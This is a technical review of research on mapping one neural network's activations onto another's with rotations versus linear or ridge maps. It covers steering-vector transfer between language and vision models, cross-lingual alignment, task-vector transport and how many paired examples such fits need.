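A simple network's internal coordinates can be changed by any invertible linear map, including stretches as well as rotations, without changing its output, as long as the weights are adjusted to match. Most modern language models rescale every activation before passing it to a layer, so within one network only rotations have this property. Two separately trained networks may still not be related by a rotation, and only experiments can show whether they are.

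### What normalisation fixes

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads a vector called the residual stream and adds its own result to it. Most transformers normalise this vector before each reading. With RMS normalisation (RMSNorm), the layer receives

n(h) = √d h / ‖h‖,

which points in the same direction as the activation h, written here as a column, but always has length √d.

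Suppose that we change the coordinates of the residual stream from h to Mh, for some invertible matrix M. The network behaves as before only if the next layer's weights can absorb the change. These weights act linearly, so there must be a matrix T with n(Mh) = T n(h) for every h. Murphy and Brostow prove that such a T exists only if M is an orthogonal map times one scale factor:

1. Writing out both sides and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives M⁻¹T h = (‖h‖/‖Mh‖) h. The matrix M⁻¹T therefore changes only the length of each vector, never its direction.
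2. A matrix like this must rescale all vectors by the same factor. If it rescaled two perpendicular vectors differently, their sum would change direction.
3. The ratio ‖h‖/‖Mh‖ is therefore the same for every h, so M multiplies all lengths by one number. Only a scaled orthogonal map does that.

For example, suppose M doubles the first of two coordinates. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) keep their directions, so T would have to be the identity. But (1, 1) points along (0.71, 0.71) before the stretch and along (0.89, 0.45) after it, and the identity cannot map the first to the second.

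Layer normalisation (LayerNorm), an older variant, also subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate is another change that doesn't affect the layers' input.

The proof means that the angles between a network's activations are a property of the network, not of its coordinates. Murphy and Brostow point out that this constrains one model at a time. Two clouds differ by exactly a rotation and a rescaling only if the dot products within one are proportional to those within the other, and normalisation doesn't make them proportional across two networks.

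Theory does not guarantee that the map between two language models is a rotation. Murphy and Brostow cite proofs that training a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a cross-entropy loss determines its representation only up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch and shear.

The two results can be combined when two models of equal width make identical predictions and both normalise their final activations to length √d. The linear map between these activations must then preserve their length, so it must be orthogonal if the activations are varied enough. But real models never make identical predictions, and the argument does not cover earlier layers.

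Murphy and Brostow also trained small image classifiers that replaced LayerNorm with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. Relative to a ridge map, the rotation did at least as well in these networks as in those with LayerNorm. They note that this does not rule out normalisation as the cause, because the replacement allows only reorderings, sign changes and one overall rescaling, which are also scaled orthogonal maps. They conjecture that networks come to agree on the relations between concepts because they learn about the same world, but have not tested this.

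### Rotating word vectors between language models

The points in Murphy and Brostow's main experiment are not activations. For each word they compute a J-lens vector, the direction in which a small push to the activation most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, then or later in the text. The calculation has two steps:

1. Measure how a small change in the activation at the chosen layer changes the final layer's activations at the same and later positions. Adding up these effects over the later positions and averaging over many passages gives a d-by-d matrix, J.
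2. Multiply Jᵀ by the word's output weights, the vector that the model uses to score that word at the end.

A word's J-lens vector is a kind of probe, since its dot product with a small change in the activation predicts how much the word's score will rise. Murphy and Brostow also use it as a steering vector, and a rotation transforms probes and steering vectors in the same way.

The study used 17 language models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters from five families: Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3. Pairing models of similar size from different families gave 56 pairs, counting each direction separately. For each pair, the study fitted the maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no stem with the fitting words.

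The test compares how steering towards one word changes the probabilities of others. Pushing a model towards "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow added each mapped vector to the receiving model's activations and recorded how the log-probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They subtracted the average change for each steering word and for each affected word, so that words that become more likely under any push could not inflate the result. They computed the rank correlation between these changes and those caused by the receiving model's own vector for the same word.

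| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after whitening each model | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The plain rotation reaches 92% of the ridge map's correlation at both depths. For the steered word itself, the rotation does at least as well as the ridge map. In the middle layers, it made the steered word the top candidate in 95.5% of tests, compared with 91.7% for the ridge map and 98.2% for the model's own vector. In late layers, it matched or beat the ridge map in 49 of the 56 pairs.

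The geometry fits less well than the steering results suggest. The shape similarity in late layers is 0.77, compared with a chance level of 0.40, measured by shuffling the words. At 0.77, the best rotation and scale factor still leave 1 − 0.77², or about 41%, of the target's squared norm unexplained, even on the words used to fit them. Steering tolerates more error, because a vector that points in roughly the right direction can still push the right words up in roughly the right order.

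The score also doesn't show that the two models behave alike. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own J-lens vector for the same word, the side effects in models from different families had a rank correlation of only about 0.44 to 0.51. The mapped vectors score higher because both sides of their comparison are measured in the same receiving model.

Part of the agreement comes from the output weights. Murphy and Brostow replaced all the intermediate layers of ten models with random ones and kept the trained output weights. The CKA between the J-lens vectors of different families was still 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the trained models. Untrained layers pass the output weights back almost unchanged, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

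Murphy and Brostow repeated the steering test with ordinary activations, averaging them for each word over text snippets that end in that word. The rotation scored 0.81 and the ridge map 0.89, so the rotation again reached about 91% of the ridge map's score. Averaging removes much of what is specific to each context, so single activations probably fit less well.

### What whitening adds

Murphy and Brostow whitened both sets of vectors to equalise their variances, fitted a rotation between them, and then undid the whitening on the target side. With points as rows, the combined map is

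W = C_X^(−1/2) R C_Y^(1/2),

where C_X and C_Y are the two covariance matrices. They mixed each covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity, which stops the whitening from amplifying very weak directions. The result comes within 0.01 of the ridge map at both depths.

Murphy and Brostow conclude that the ridge map's advantage comes from rescaling each model's axes and not from shear. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because a rotation between whitened clouds can reproduce any invertible linear map once the whitening is undone. If Y = XA exactly, then C_Y = AᵀC_X A, so the matrix Q = C_X^(1/2) A C_Y^(−1/2) satisfies QᵀQ = I. The whitened clouds therefore differ by the orthogonal map Q, and undoing the whitening recovers A, including any shear.

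For example, if the first cloud varies equally in all directions and the shear that moves (x, y) to (x + y, y) maps it to the second, the rotation fitted after whitening is a clockwise turn of 26.6 degrees, which is the closest rotation to the shear. The remaining part of the shear is a stretch, which comes entirely from the second cloud's covariance.

The paired activations are still needed only to determine a rotation. The rest of the map comes from each model's covariance, which can be estimated from unpaired activations.

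A few extreme directions do not explain the gap between the plain rotation and the ridge map. Removing the ten strongest directions from each model in the middle layers lowered the cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and the model's own vectors by 0.016, while whitening raised it by 0.095.

### Between vision and language models

Murphy and Brostow also rotated vectors between language models and three groups of models that handle images. Qwen3-VL answers questions about images and SDXL generates images from text, and both learned from images paired with text. The third group consists of 19 image classifiers, trained without text on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos, to sort images into 1,000 numbered classes.

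| Test | Rotation | Ridge map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model steers image classifier (rise in target's score) | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier steers language model (rise in target's score) | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

The last two rows give the change in the target's log-odds relative to the other classes or words, so a rise of 3.1 multiplies the odds by about 22. The transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of a language model and an image classifier.

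The Qwen3-VL figures use a separate steering strength for each map, chosen on other objects. At equal strength, the ridge map reached 85% and the rotation 72%, which whitening raised to 82%. Rotated GloVe vectors, which are built only from which words tend to occur near each other, reached 51%, so general word similarity can produce much of the effect without any language model.

With the image classifiers, both maps had less than 30% of the effect of the receiver's own vector. About two thirds of the rise in score also went to related classes. The rotation raised the target above all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

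The rotation has 84 to 85% of the ridge map's effect, but this is weak evidence that the true relation is a rotation. There were fewer than 600 class names to fit on, and the ridge map into language models had the very heavy penalty described earlier. With so few pairs, a more flexible map is unlikely to capture any stretching in the true relation.

The same applies to Murphy and Brostow's test on video classifiers, in which a rotation fitted on 318 actions reached 98% of the ridge map's effect. One of the networks lacks the kind of normalisation used in the proof, and its internal coordinates can be stretched channel by channel without changing its output. Rotations to and from that network still worked about as well as ridge maps, so a rotation can do well without that normalisation.

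Agreement between J-lens vectors also depends on how a network was trained. Murphy and Brostow added trained linear classifiers to image encoders that had learned without labels. The encoders' J-lens vectors agreed less with those of language models than vectors from networks with random layers did, although the encoders' ordinary activations did align.

### Models that each learned one language

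*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* fitted rotations between the sentence activations of nine 125-million-parameter Goldfish models, small language models each trained on a single language. Nine models give 36 language pairs, or 72 directions. The study used about 5,000 translated sentences for each pair, four fifths of them for fitting. Each sentence's activation was an average over its tokens, with more weight on later ones.

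They compared a rotation with an affine map fitted with a ridge penalty and with a small neural network. For every test sentence, they found the nearest activation in the other language by cosine similarity and counted how often it belonged to the correct translation.

| Map | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 0.439 |
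| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The rotation finds the most translations but has a higher squared error than either flexible map, partly because squared error depends on vector length and cosine similarity does not. When two clouds match only partly, shorter predictions have a lower squared error, but a rotation cannot shorten vectors.

We can estimate how much the lack of a scale factor adds to the rotation's error. The clouds' coordinates are unrelated before the fit, so the error of 2.258 without a map is roughly the sum of their two sizes. If the clouds are equally large, a rotation with the best single scale factor would have an error of about 0.58, which would close about 40% of the gap to the affine map and leave the retrieval score unchanged. Unlike the study's rotation, the affine map also includes a shift.

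The other reason is that the affine map shrinks noisy directions more than others, as least squares does whenever the source cloud is noisy. It halves a coordinate that is half signal and half noise, but that coordinate may be what separates two similar sentences.

For example, suppose the correct translation is at (4, 3, 1), a similar sentence is at (3, 4, −1), and a rotation maps the source sentence to (3.3, 3.9, 0.5). The two candidates have the same length, so the one with the larger dot product with the mapped point is closer to it in angle. The dot products are 25.4 for the correct translation and 25.0 for the other sentence. Halving the mapped point's third coordinate changes them to 25.15 and 25.25, which makes the wrong sentence the closer one.

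The researchers give a similar reason, that a rotation preserves all angles in the source cloud while the other maps rescale its axes unevenly. A rotation is therefore better for nearest-neighbour search, and an affine map is better when a later step needs accurate values.

The researchers then tested whether the receiving model could use the rotated activations. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", took its activations at the country's name, rotated them, and substituted them for a different country's activations in another language's model. They counted a trial as a success if the probability of the first country's capital rose.

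Rotated English activations succeeded in 66 to 85% of cases across five languages. Activations from the receiving model itself succeeded in 76 to 98%, random vectors with the right mean and covariance in about half, and English activations without the rotation in fewer than half. The rotation was computed from averages over whole sentences, but it also worked on a single word in the middle of a prompt and on a different task.

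The success rates somewhat overstate how well the rotations work, because the researchers chose the layer where the replacement starts for each language partly by how well the rotation did. A rise in probability also doesn't mean that the model gives the other capital as its answer. With a fixed starting layer, the rotation from English to German still beat random vectors on all seven kinds of fact tested, and did so clearly on the four with the most examples.

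### Is the rotation between two training runs random?

A fitted rotation can also show how two models' coordinates relate. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 512-dimensional activations. Each copy was trained from a different random start. McCann fitted a rotation from each of eight copies to the ninth at seven points in the network, for 56 fits in total.

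The fitted matrices looked like random orthogonal matrices. Their average distance from the identity was 31.99, close to the √(2d) = 32.00 typical of a random orthogonal matrix in 512 dimensions. The eigenvalues of all 56 matrices were spread evenly around the unit circle, as they are for a large random orthogonal matrix. McCann concludes that separately trained models differ by a uniformly random rotation.

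Decomposition routines arbitrarily fill in directions that the data leave undetermined, which could produce the same result. McCann describes the fitting data only as "a single batch". The study collected 65,536 activations per model, 128 for each dimension, so few directions would be entirely undetermined if the fits used all of them. But before the first layer, the activations vary in very few directions, and noise must determine most of the map. The eight fits there also passed the eigenvalue test, so fits pass the test whether or not the data determine the rotation.

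A comparison within a single training run suggests that arbitrary directions are not the whole explanation. McCann fitted a rotation between an early and a final version of one copy at the fourth layer, and its distance from the identity was only 16.81. The squared distance is 2d − 2 tr(R), so the trace is about 371. A direction filled in at random adds about zero to the trace and no direction can add more than 1, so at most about 141 of the 512 directions could have been arbitrary. If the fits between copies used similar data, the data determined most directions in those rotations too.

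A rotation determined by the data can look random without being uniformly random. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along and the last one to the front is exactly 32 from the identity and has perfectly evenly spaced eigenvalues, so it would pass both tests despite its simple structure. McCann separately ruled out simple reorderings, since the nearest one was 29.6 away, about as far as for a random matrix. Other structured maps remain possible. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann names the claim of uniform randomness and the single comparison within a training run as the results most in need of scrutiny.

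Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that represent each activation using a few "features" from a large learned set. An SAE's decoder holds one direction per feature. McCann matched the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different copies without rotating them first, and their average cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93. If the copies' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among the roughly 4,000 features would typically have a similarity below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started training from the same random directions and moved little.

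SAE reconstruction scores are also limited evidence that the rotation fits well. In most layers, an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than always predicting the mean. After the rotation, it explained 85 to 99% of the variance. But in McCann's tests on a much smaller model, random vectors with the right mean and covariance scored 94 to 98%. A high score therefore shows that the rotated cloud has the right overall shape, but doesn't show that each point lands near its partner.

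Comparing individual features is more informative because it uses the pairing. McCann measured how strongly each feature's activity correlated between two copies on the same text. The average correlation was at most 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. McCann attributes the remaining mismatch to a smaller, non-rotational part of the relation between the copies.

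McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before moving them between training runs and predicts that they will steer better, but tested only unrotated vectors, which had the wrong effect. Murphy and Brostow's results support this prediction for models from different families.

### Moving weight changes between models

Rotations can also transfer weight changes between models. A task vector is the change in a model's weights from further training on one task. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, moved task vectors between models of different widths.

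A layer's weight matrix turns an input activation into an output activation, so its task vector has two sets of coordinates. Rinaldi and colleagues fit one rotation between the two models' inputs to the layer and another between their outputs. The moved task vector in effect rotates the new model's input into the old model's coordinates, applies the original change, and rotates the result back. When the new model is wider, the rotations preserve the overall size of the change.

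The main test moved task vectors for eight image classification tasks to a wider image model. That model averaged 58.8% accuracy without further training and 90.4% after training on each task. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the moved task vector. Each batch has 32 images, and each image supplies many activations.

| Batches used to fit the maps | Rotations | Unpenalised least squares | Least squares with a penalty |
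|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.8 | −16.4 | −1.1 |
| 2 | +7.8 | −6.5 | +0.8 |
| 5 | +7.9 | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| 50 | +10.7 | not reported | not reported |

Unpenalised least squares fails because the activations from a few batches barely vary in some directions. A random change to the weights, moved with the same rotations, raised accuracy by less than half a point, so the task vector's gain depends on its content. Even with 50 batches, the moved task vector recovers only a third of what training achieves.

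The gain was larger between two models of the same design that had learned from different images: 15.2 points with 20 examples per class, nearly half of the 32.0 points gained from training. In a separate test, Rinaldi and colleagues moved task vectors from a large language model to a smaller one, T5-Large, and trained a simple classifier on the smaller model's activations. With 20 batches of data, the task vectors raised accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9%. With 100 batches, they added only 3.9 points, because the classifier could learn more from the unmodified activations.

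These tests show that rotations are more stable than least squares when data is scarce, but they give little evidence of how close the true relation is to a rotation. Rinaldi and colleagues report that rotation raised the cosine similarity between the two models' activations by 328% on average on new images. The increase is relative to a low starting value, so it doesn't show how well the rotated activations match.

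Affine maps are still more common than rotations for moving tools between models of different sizes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses them to move SAE weights from small language models to larger ones, which takes less computation than training an SAE on the larger model from scratch. With an affine map, the encoder and decoder need different transformation rules, as probes and steering vectors do.

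An affine map can sometimes connect one language model's final activations to another's output layer well enough to generate text. It works only for pairs with similar vocabularies and a large enough source model, and it works much better from a stronger model to a weaker one than in the other direction. A rotation between clouds of equal width has the same error in both directions. Success in only one direction therefore suggests that the weaker model's activations lack information the stronger model needs, which no map can restore.

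## How well do rotations fitted on few pairs work in practice?

If the noise has half the variance of the activations, the sample-size rule requires about five pairs per dimension to fit a rotation with a relative squared error of 5%. Researchers often have far fewer pairs, but many still report that the fitted rotation works.

*Fair Fact-Checking* fits its method, RoSh (for rotation and shift), on 750 factual claims in English and another language. Sharma and colleagues' method, Rotate2Think, rotates a question's average activation onto the average activation of the reasoning that follows. They fit it on at most 30 solved problems from each of three datasets. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, rotate Korean emotion words onto English ones and back, using fewer than 200 translations. Balestriero and LeCun rotate an image network's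 activations onto a text network's, using 100 to 30,000 image-caption pairs.

| Study | Pairs | Dimensions | Pairs the rule asks for | Baseline with only a mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fair Fact-Checking* | 750 | 3,072 to 8,192 | 15,000 to 41,000 | Yes, it gave 43% of the gain |
| Jung and colleagues | 167 or 188 | 256, or the full width | 1,275 for 256 dimensions | Yes, it beat the rotation |
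| Sharma and colleagues | At most 90 | Several thousand | Over 10,000 | No |
| Balestriero and LeCun | 100 to 30,000 | 384 for text, 768 for images | About 20,000 | Not possible, the widths differ |

The last row uses a noise level estimated from the study's own data. The other rows assume noise with half the variance of the activations, and the third row also assumes widths typical of models that size.

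### How much does the mean shift do alone?

Every map in the table also moves one cloud's mean onto the other's. This shift has only d parameters and doesn't need paired data, so it can be estimated well even from a small sample. When both clouds come from the same model, comparing the map with a baseline that only shifts the mean shows how much the rotation adds.

Jung and colleagues looked for lexical gaps between Korean and English, which are words in one language with no single-word equivalent in the other. They put emotion adjectives into the sentence "I am X" and embedded them with language models trained on Korean and English. They fitted rotations on 80% of the known translations, repeating this for 100 random splits and ten combinations of model and layer. Their "unaligned" embeddings are centred separately for each language, so they are a shift-only baseline. The table shows how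 often a word's nearest neighbour in the other language was its correct translation.

| Embeddings | English words, fitted | English words, held out | Korean words, fitted | Korean words, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred only, all dimensions | 42% | 42% | 43% | 42% |
| Rotated, all dimensions | 99.9% | 18% | 99% | 16% |
| Centred only, 256 dimensions | 39% | 35% | 38% | 36% |
| Rotated, 256 dimensions | 99% | 20% | 98% | 19% |

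The rotation matches almost every fitted word but more than halves the accuracy on new words at full width. With so few pairs, a near-perfect fit is no evidence of a real relation. Leaving the embeddings unrotated is already a good guess, because a model trained on both languages gives them the same coordinates. The rotation replaces that guess with an arbitrary turn in every direction that the pairs don't determine.

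Cutting the embeddings to 256 dimensions helps little because 167 pairs are too few to determine a rotation there either. By the rule, they are enough for about 34 dimensions. Among the rotated versions, those with 64 and 128 dimensions gave the best held-out retrieval, but the unrotated embeddings at full width did better.

Part of that lead may come from how Jung and colleagues chose the ten combinations. They kept those whose embeddings best separated true translations from mismatched pairs before any rotation, which favours the unrotated versions.

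The method was historically successful at word translation, but we can infer little from that about aligning two languages inside one model. The word embeddings of the 2010s usually came from a separate training run for each language, so their coordinates had nothing in common and some map was essential. *Fair Fact-Checking* credits Smith and colleagues (2017) with showing that the orthogonality constraint improved these maps, and Conneau and colleagues (2018) with fitting them without a dictionary.

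RoSh also works inside one model, and there the rotation did help. The models in that study judge whether a claim is true, and the score is the difference between their logits for the words TRUE and FALSE. The study measures AUROC, the probability that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. These are the averages over eight models and seven languages on 750 held-out claims:

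| Treatment of the non-English activations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Rotation and shift (RoSh) | 0.853 |
| Ridge map | 0.786 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled pairs | 0.621 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |

The shift alone raises AUROC by 0.014, and adding the rotation raises it by another 0.019. The shift helps because the activation still passes through later, nonlinear layers. If the model's answer were a linear function of the shifted activation, the shift would add the same number to every claim's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

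The shuffled and random rotations score far below no intervention, so they are easy controls to beat. The shift-only arm is a harder control, but the study's design puts it at a disadvantage. RoSh acts at up to three layers per language, chosen by a search that maximised the AUROC of the rotation and shift together. The other arms use the same layers, although a shift alone might work better at different ones.

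The gain is also uneven, with about two thirds of it coming from the two smallest models, Llama-3B and Mistral-7B. The Arabic score on Llama-3B rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and the Portuguese score on Mistral-7B rose from 0.646 to 0.896. Average gains on the other six models ranged from 0.010 to 0.027.

One outside comparison favours the rotation. On KLAR, a multilingual test of factual knowledge, RoSh raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B by 4.64 points. A rival method's best variant, a mean shift, raised it by 0.74 points, but the two results come from different splits of the data.

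Sharma and colleagues ran no shift-only baseline, even though that baseline matters most for their method. The method, Rotate2Think, inserts the predicted reasoning vector into the model's input as a single position between the markers that open and close the model's reasoning. The reasoning vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.93 to their mean, so only about 14% of a typical vector's squared length is perpendicular to the mean. Most of the inserted vector is therefore the same for every question.

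The rest depends on a rotation fitted to very few pairs, and the paper describes the fit inconsistently. According to the main text, each solved problem supplies one pair, for at most 90 pairs from three datasets. An appendix instead describes averaging the problems in each dataset and fitting the rotation to those averages. Three averages span only two dimensions after centring, so the rotation would be arbitrary in all the others.

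Rotate2Think improved accuracy in 30 of 32 combinations of model, mode and benchmark. Sixteen of these are on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and in ten of them the gain was a single problem. Each result comes from one run, mostly with random sampling. The improvement is too consistent to dismiss, but the rotation may not be the cause. Inserting the mean reasoning vector by itself, or an unrelated vector of the same length, would show how much the rotation contributes.

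The method also changed how much some models wrote. With its reasoning mode off, the smaller Gemma-4 model produced 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens with the inserted vector as without it, and longer answers can by themselves raise accuracy.

A rotation fitted on text problems also helped the smaller Gemma-4 model with mathematics questions that include images. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the geometry of reasoning depends on the model rather than the type of input. But a constant vector that nudges the model into reasoning would transfer just as well.

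### Why a few hundred pairs can be enough

The sample-size rule assumes that the activations spread evenly over all d dimensions and that every direction matters equally. In real tasks, both assumptions can fail in ways that make fewer pairs sufficient.

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, at most 1.7% of the squared length of a new claim's activation lay outside the span of the 750 fitting claims, although on Llama-3B that span covers only about a quarter of the 3,072 dimensions. Refitting the rotations with the completion closest to the identity changed AUROC by less than 0.001 on both Llama-3B and Gemma-9B.

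Those checks cover two of the eight models, and both are among the narrowest. The study also reads every activation at the same position of a fixed prompt, and 1,098 of the 1,500 claims use one of three templates, about twin cities, shared borders and official languages. New claims therefore closely resemble the fitting claims. A map fitted this way could leave much more of an activation outside the span when the text is free-form.

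The pairs may not determine the rotation accurately inside their span, even when the share inside it is high. The fitted maps for Llama-3B had an average distance of 76.5 from the identity, which gives them a trace of about 146. If the arbitrary directions outside the span contribute roughly zero to the trace, the 737 or so directions inside it have an average cosine of only 0.2 with their own images.

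The fit therefore rotates a typical direction by nearly 80 degrees, although both languages share the same coordinates. Some of this rotation may reflect a real difference between the languages, but many of the 737 directions are weak, and noise probably determines where the fit maps them. These errors barely affect AUROC because weak directions contribute little to each activation. A prior that pulls the map towards the identity would be a natural improvement, but none of the study's eleven controls tests one.

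Balestriero and LeCun measured how the number of pairs affects two tasks with different demands. For captioning, they trained a small language model, using text alone, to write a caption from the text network's activation. To caption a photo, they rotated the image network's activation into the text network's space and gave the result to the language model. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures word overlap with human captions.

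| Pairs used to fit the rotation | Pairs per text dimension | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None (random rotation) | 0 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.244 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.317 |
| 1,014 | 2.6 | 0.396 |
| About 30,000 | 78 | 0.431 |
| No rotation needed (activation of the true caption) | – | 0.628 |

With a rotation fitted on 1,014 pairs, the captioner reaches 92% of the score it gets with 30,000. It reaches more than half of that score with only 100 pairs, which leave the rotation undetermined in about 285 of the 384 text dimensions. Retrieval needs a more precise fit, because telling similar scenes apart takes many more directions than describing a scene's general content. With the text network trained on photo captions, the correct caption ranked first among 1,000 for 24.6% of photos after a fit on about 1,000 pairs, and for 34.6% after a fit on 30,000.

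On test photos, the cosine similarity between a rotated image activation and the activation of its caption was 0.33 when the rotation was fitted on 1,014 pairs and about 0.40 when it was fitted on 30,000. A cosine of 0.40 corresponds to noise with roughly five times the variance of the signal. At that noise level, the rule predicts a relative error of about 1.0 for 1,014 pairs and gives about 20,000 as the number of pairs needed to reach 5%. If the 30,000-pair rotation is close to the best one, the drop in cosine from 0.40 to 0.33 implies an actual error of only about 0.35.

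The rule overestimates the error here, probably because the shared structure lies in few directions. In a similar pair of networks, the correlation between image and text activations after the best rotation was 0.70 along the text network's leading direction and had fallen to about 0.1 by the 60th. Weak directions add less error than the rule assumes if the noise along them is also small. The captioning model was also trained on activations with added noise, so it tolerates poorly aligned input.

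Unpaired data can make up for missing pairs. Refining the 100-pair rotation on about 1,000 photos and captions with their pairing hidden raised CIDEr from 0.244 to 0.294. In a separate retrieval test, a Procrustes fit on ten pairs ranked the right caption first for about 1% of photos. Given the same ten pairs and a large unpaired collection, the method of Schnaus and colleagues reached 32% in a single run with the text network best suited to it. The same method reached 6.7% with the text half of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

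### When does a linear map overtake the rotation?

If the true relation involves some stretching, a linear map should become more accurate than the rotation once there are enough pairs. We can estimate how many pairs that takes from the earlier error formulas.

Suppose that the best possible rotation misses part of the true relation, and call the resulting squared error β times the noise in the target. With n pairs in d dimensions, the fitted rotation adds an error of about d/(2n) + β, in units of the noise. Unpenalised least squares adds about d/(n − d) for new activations. (This is more than the earlier d/n because it allows for the random spread of the sample.) Setting the two equal gives the crossover:

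| Error from the missing stretch, relative to the noise (β) | Crossover, in pairs per dimension | Crossover at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 7,300 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 27,600 |
| 0.01 | 52 | 213,000 |

A well-chosen ridge penalty lowers the linear map's error at every sample size, so the linear map overtakes the rotation with fewer pairs. A badly chosen penalty can make the rotation look more accurate when a well-tuned linear map would beat it.

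*Fair Fact-Checking* reports that its ridge map scored 0.786, below the untouched baseline, and concludes that the orthogonality constraint explains the rotation's advantage. But the study used one fixed penalty, set to 1% of the average eigenvalue of XᵀX. With 750 pairs in thousands of dimensions, most of those eigenvalues are zero, so the penalty is less than 0.3% of the average nonzero one. The ridge map is therefore close to an unpenalised fit, which reproduces the noise in the 750 pairs. The experiment shows only that a rotation beats a nearly unpenalised map when pairs are scarce, as the theory already predicts.

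When Murphy and Brostow tuned the penalty on held-out classes, the ridge map outperformed the rotation even with fewer than 600 pairs. But their test favoured ridge maps, because they added a mapped direction to an activation and could correct the direction's length with a single strength setting. RoSh replaces the whole activation, and a heavily penalised map would shrink the replacement towards the English mean and erase much of the information about the claim.

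Rinaldi and colleagues, who moved weight changes between image models, come closest to giving a learning curve for both maps. The rotation was more accurate than penalised least squares by 6.9 points with one batch of images, 7.0 with two and 6.4 with five. The gap had narrowed only slightly by five batches, where the comparison stopped.

Balestriero and LeCun varied the number of pairs only for the rotation, but they compared it with other maps at 30,000 pairs. They fitted each map on photos from Flickr and tested the captions on both Flickr and COCO, a different photo collection.

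| Map from image to text activations | CIDEr on Flickr | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Small neural network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

With about six pairs per image dimension, the linear map does slightly better than the rotation on photos like those it was fitted on and much worse on other photos. The number of free parameters can't explain this, because the rotation has only 4% fewer. Image vectors have 5,120 dimensions and text vectors 384, so the rotation has 1.89 million free parameters and the linear map 1.97 million.

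The more likely reason is that the linear map learns how strongly each direction predicts captions on Flickr, and those strengths change on COCO. In another experiment that supports this, Balestriero and LeCun kept the rotation and added one adjustable stretch per direction, fitted on the same Flickr pairs. This raised the Flickr score by at most 0.017 and lowered the COCO score by 0.053.
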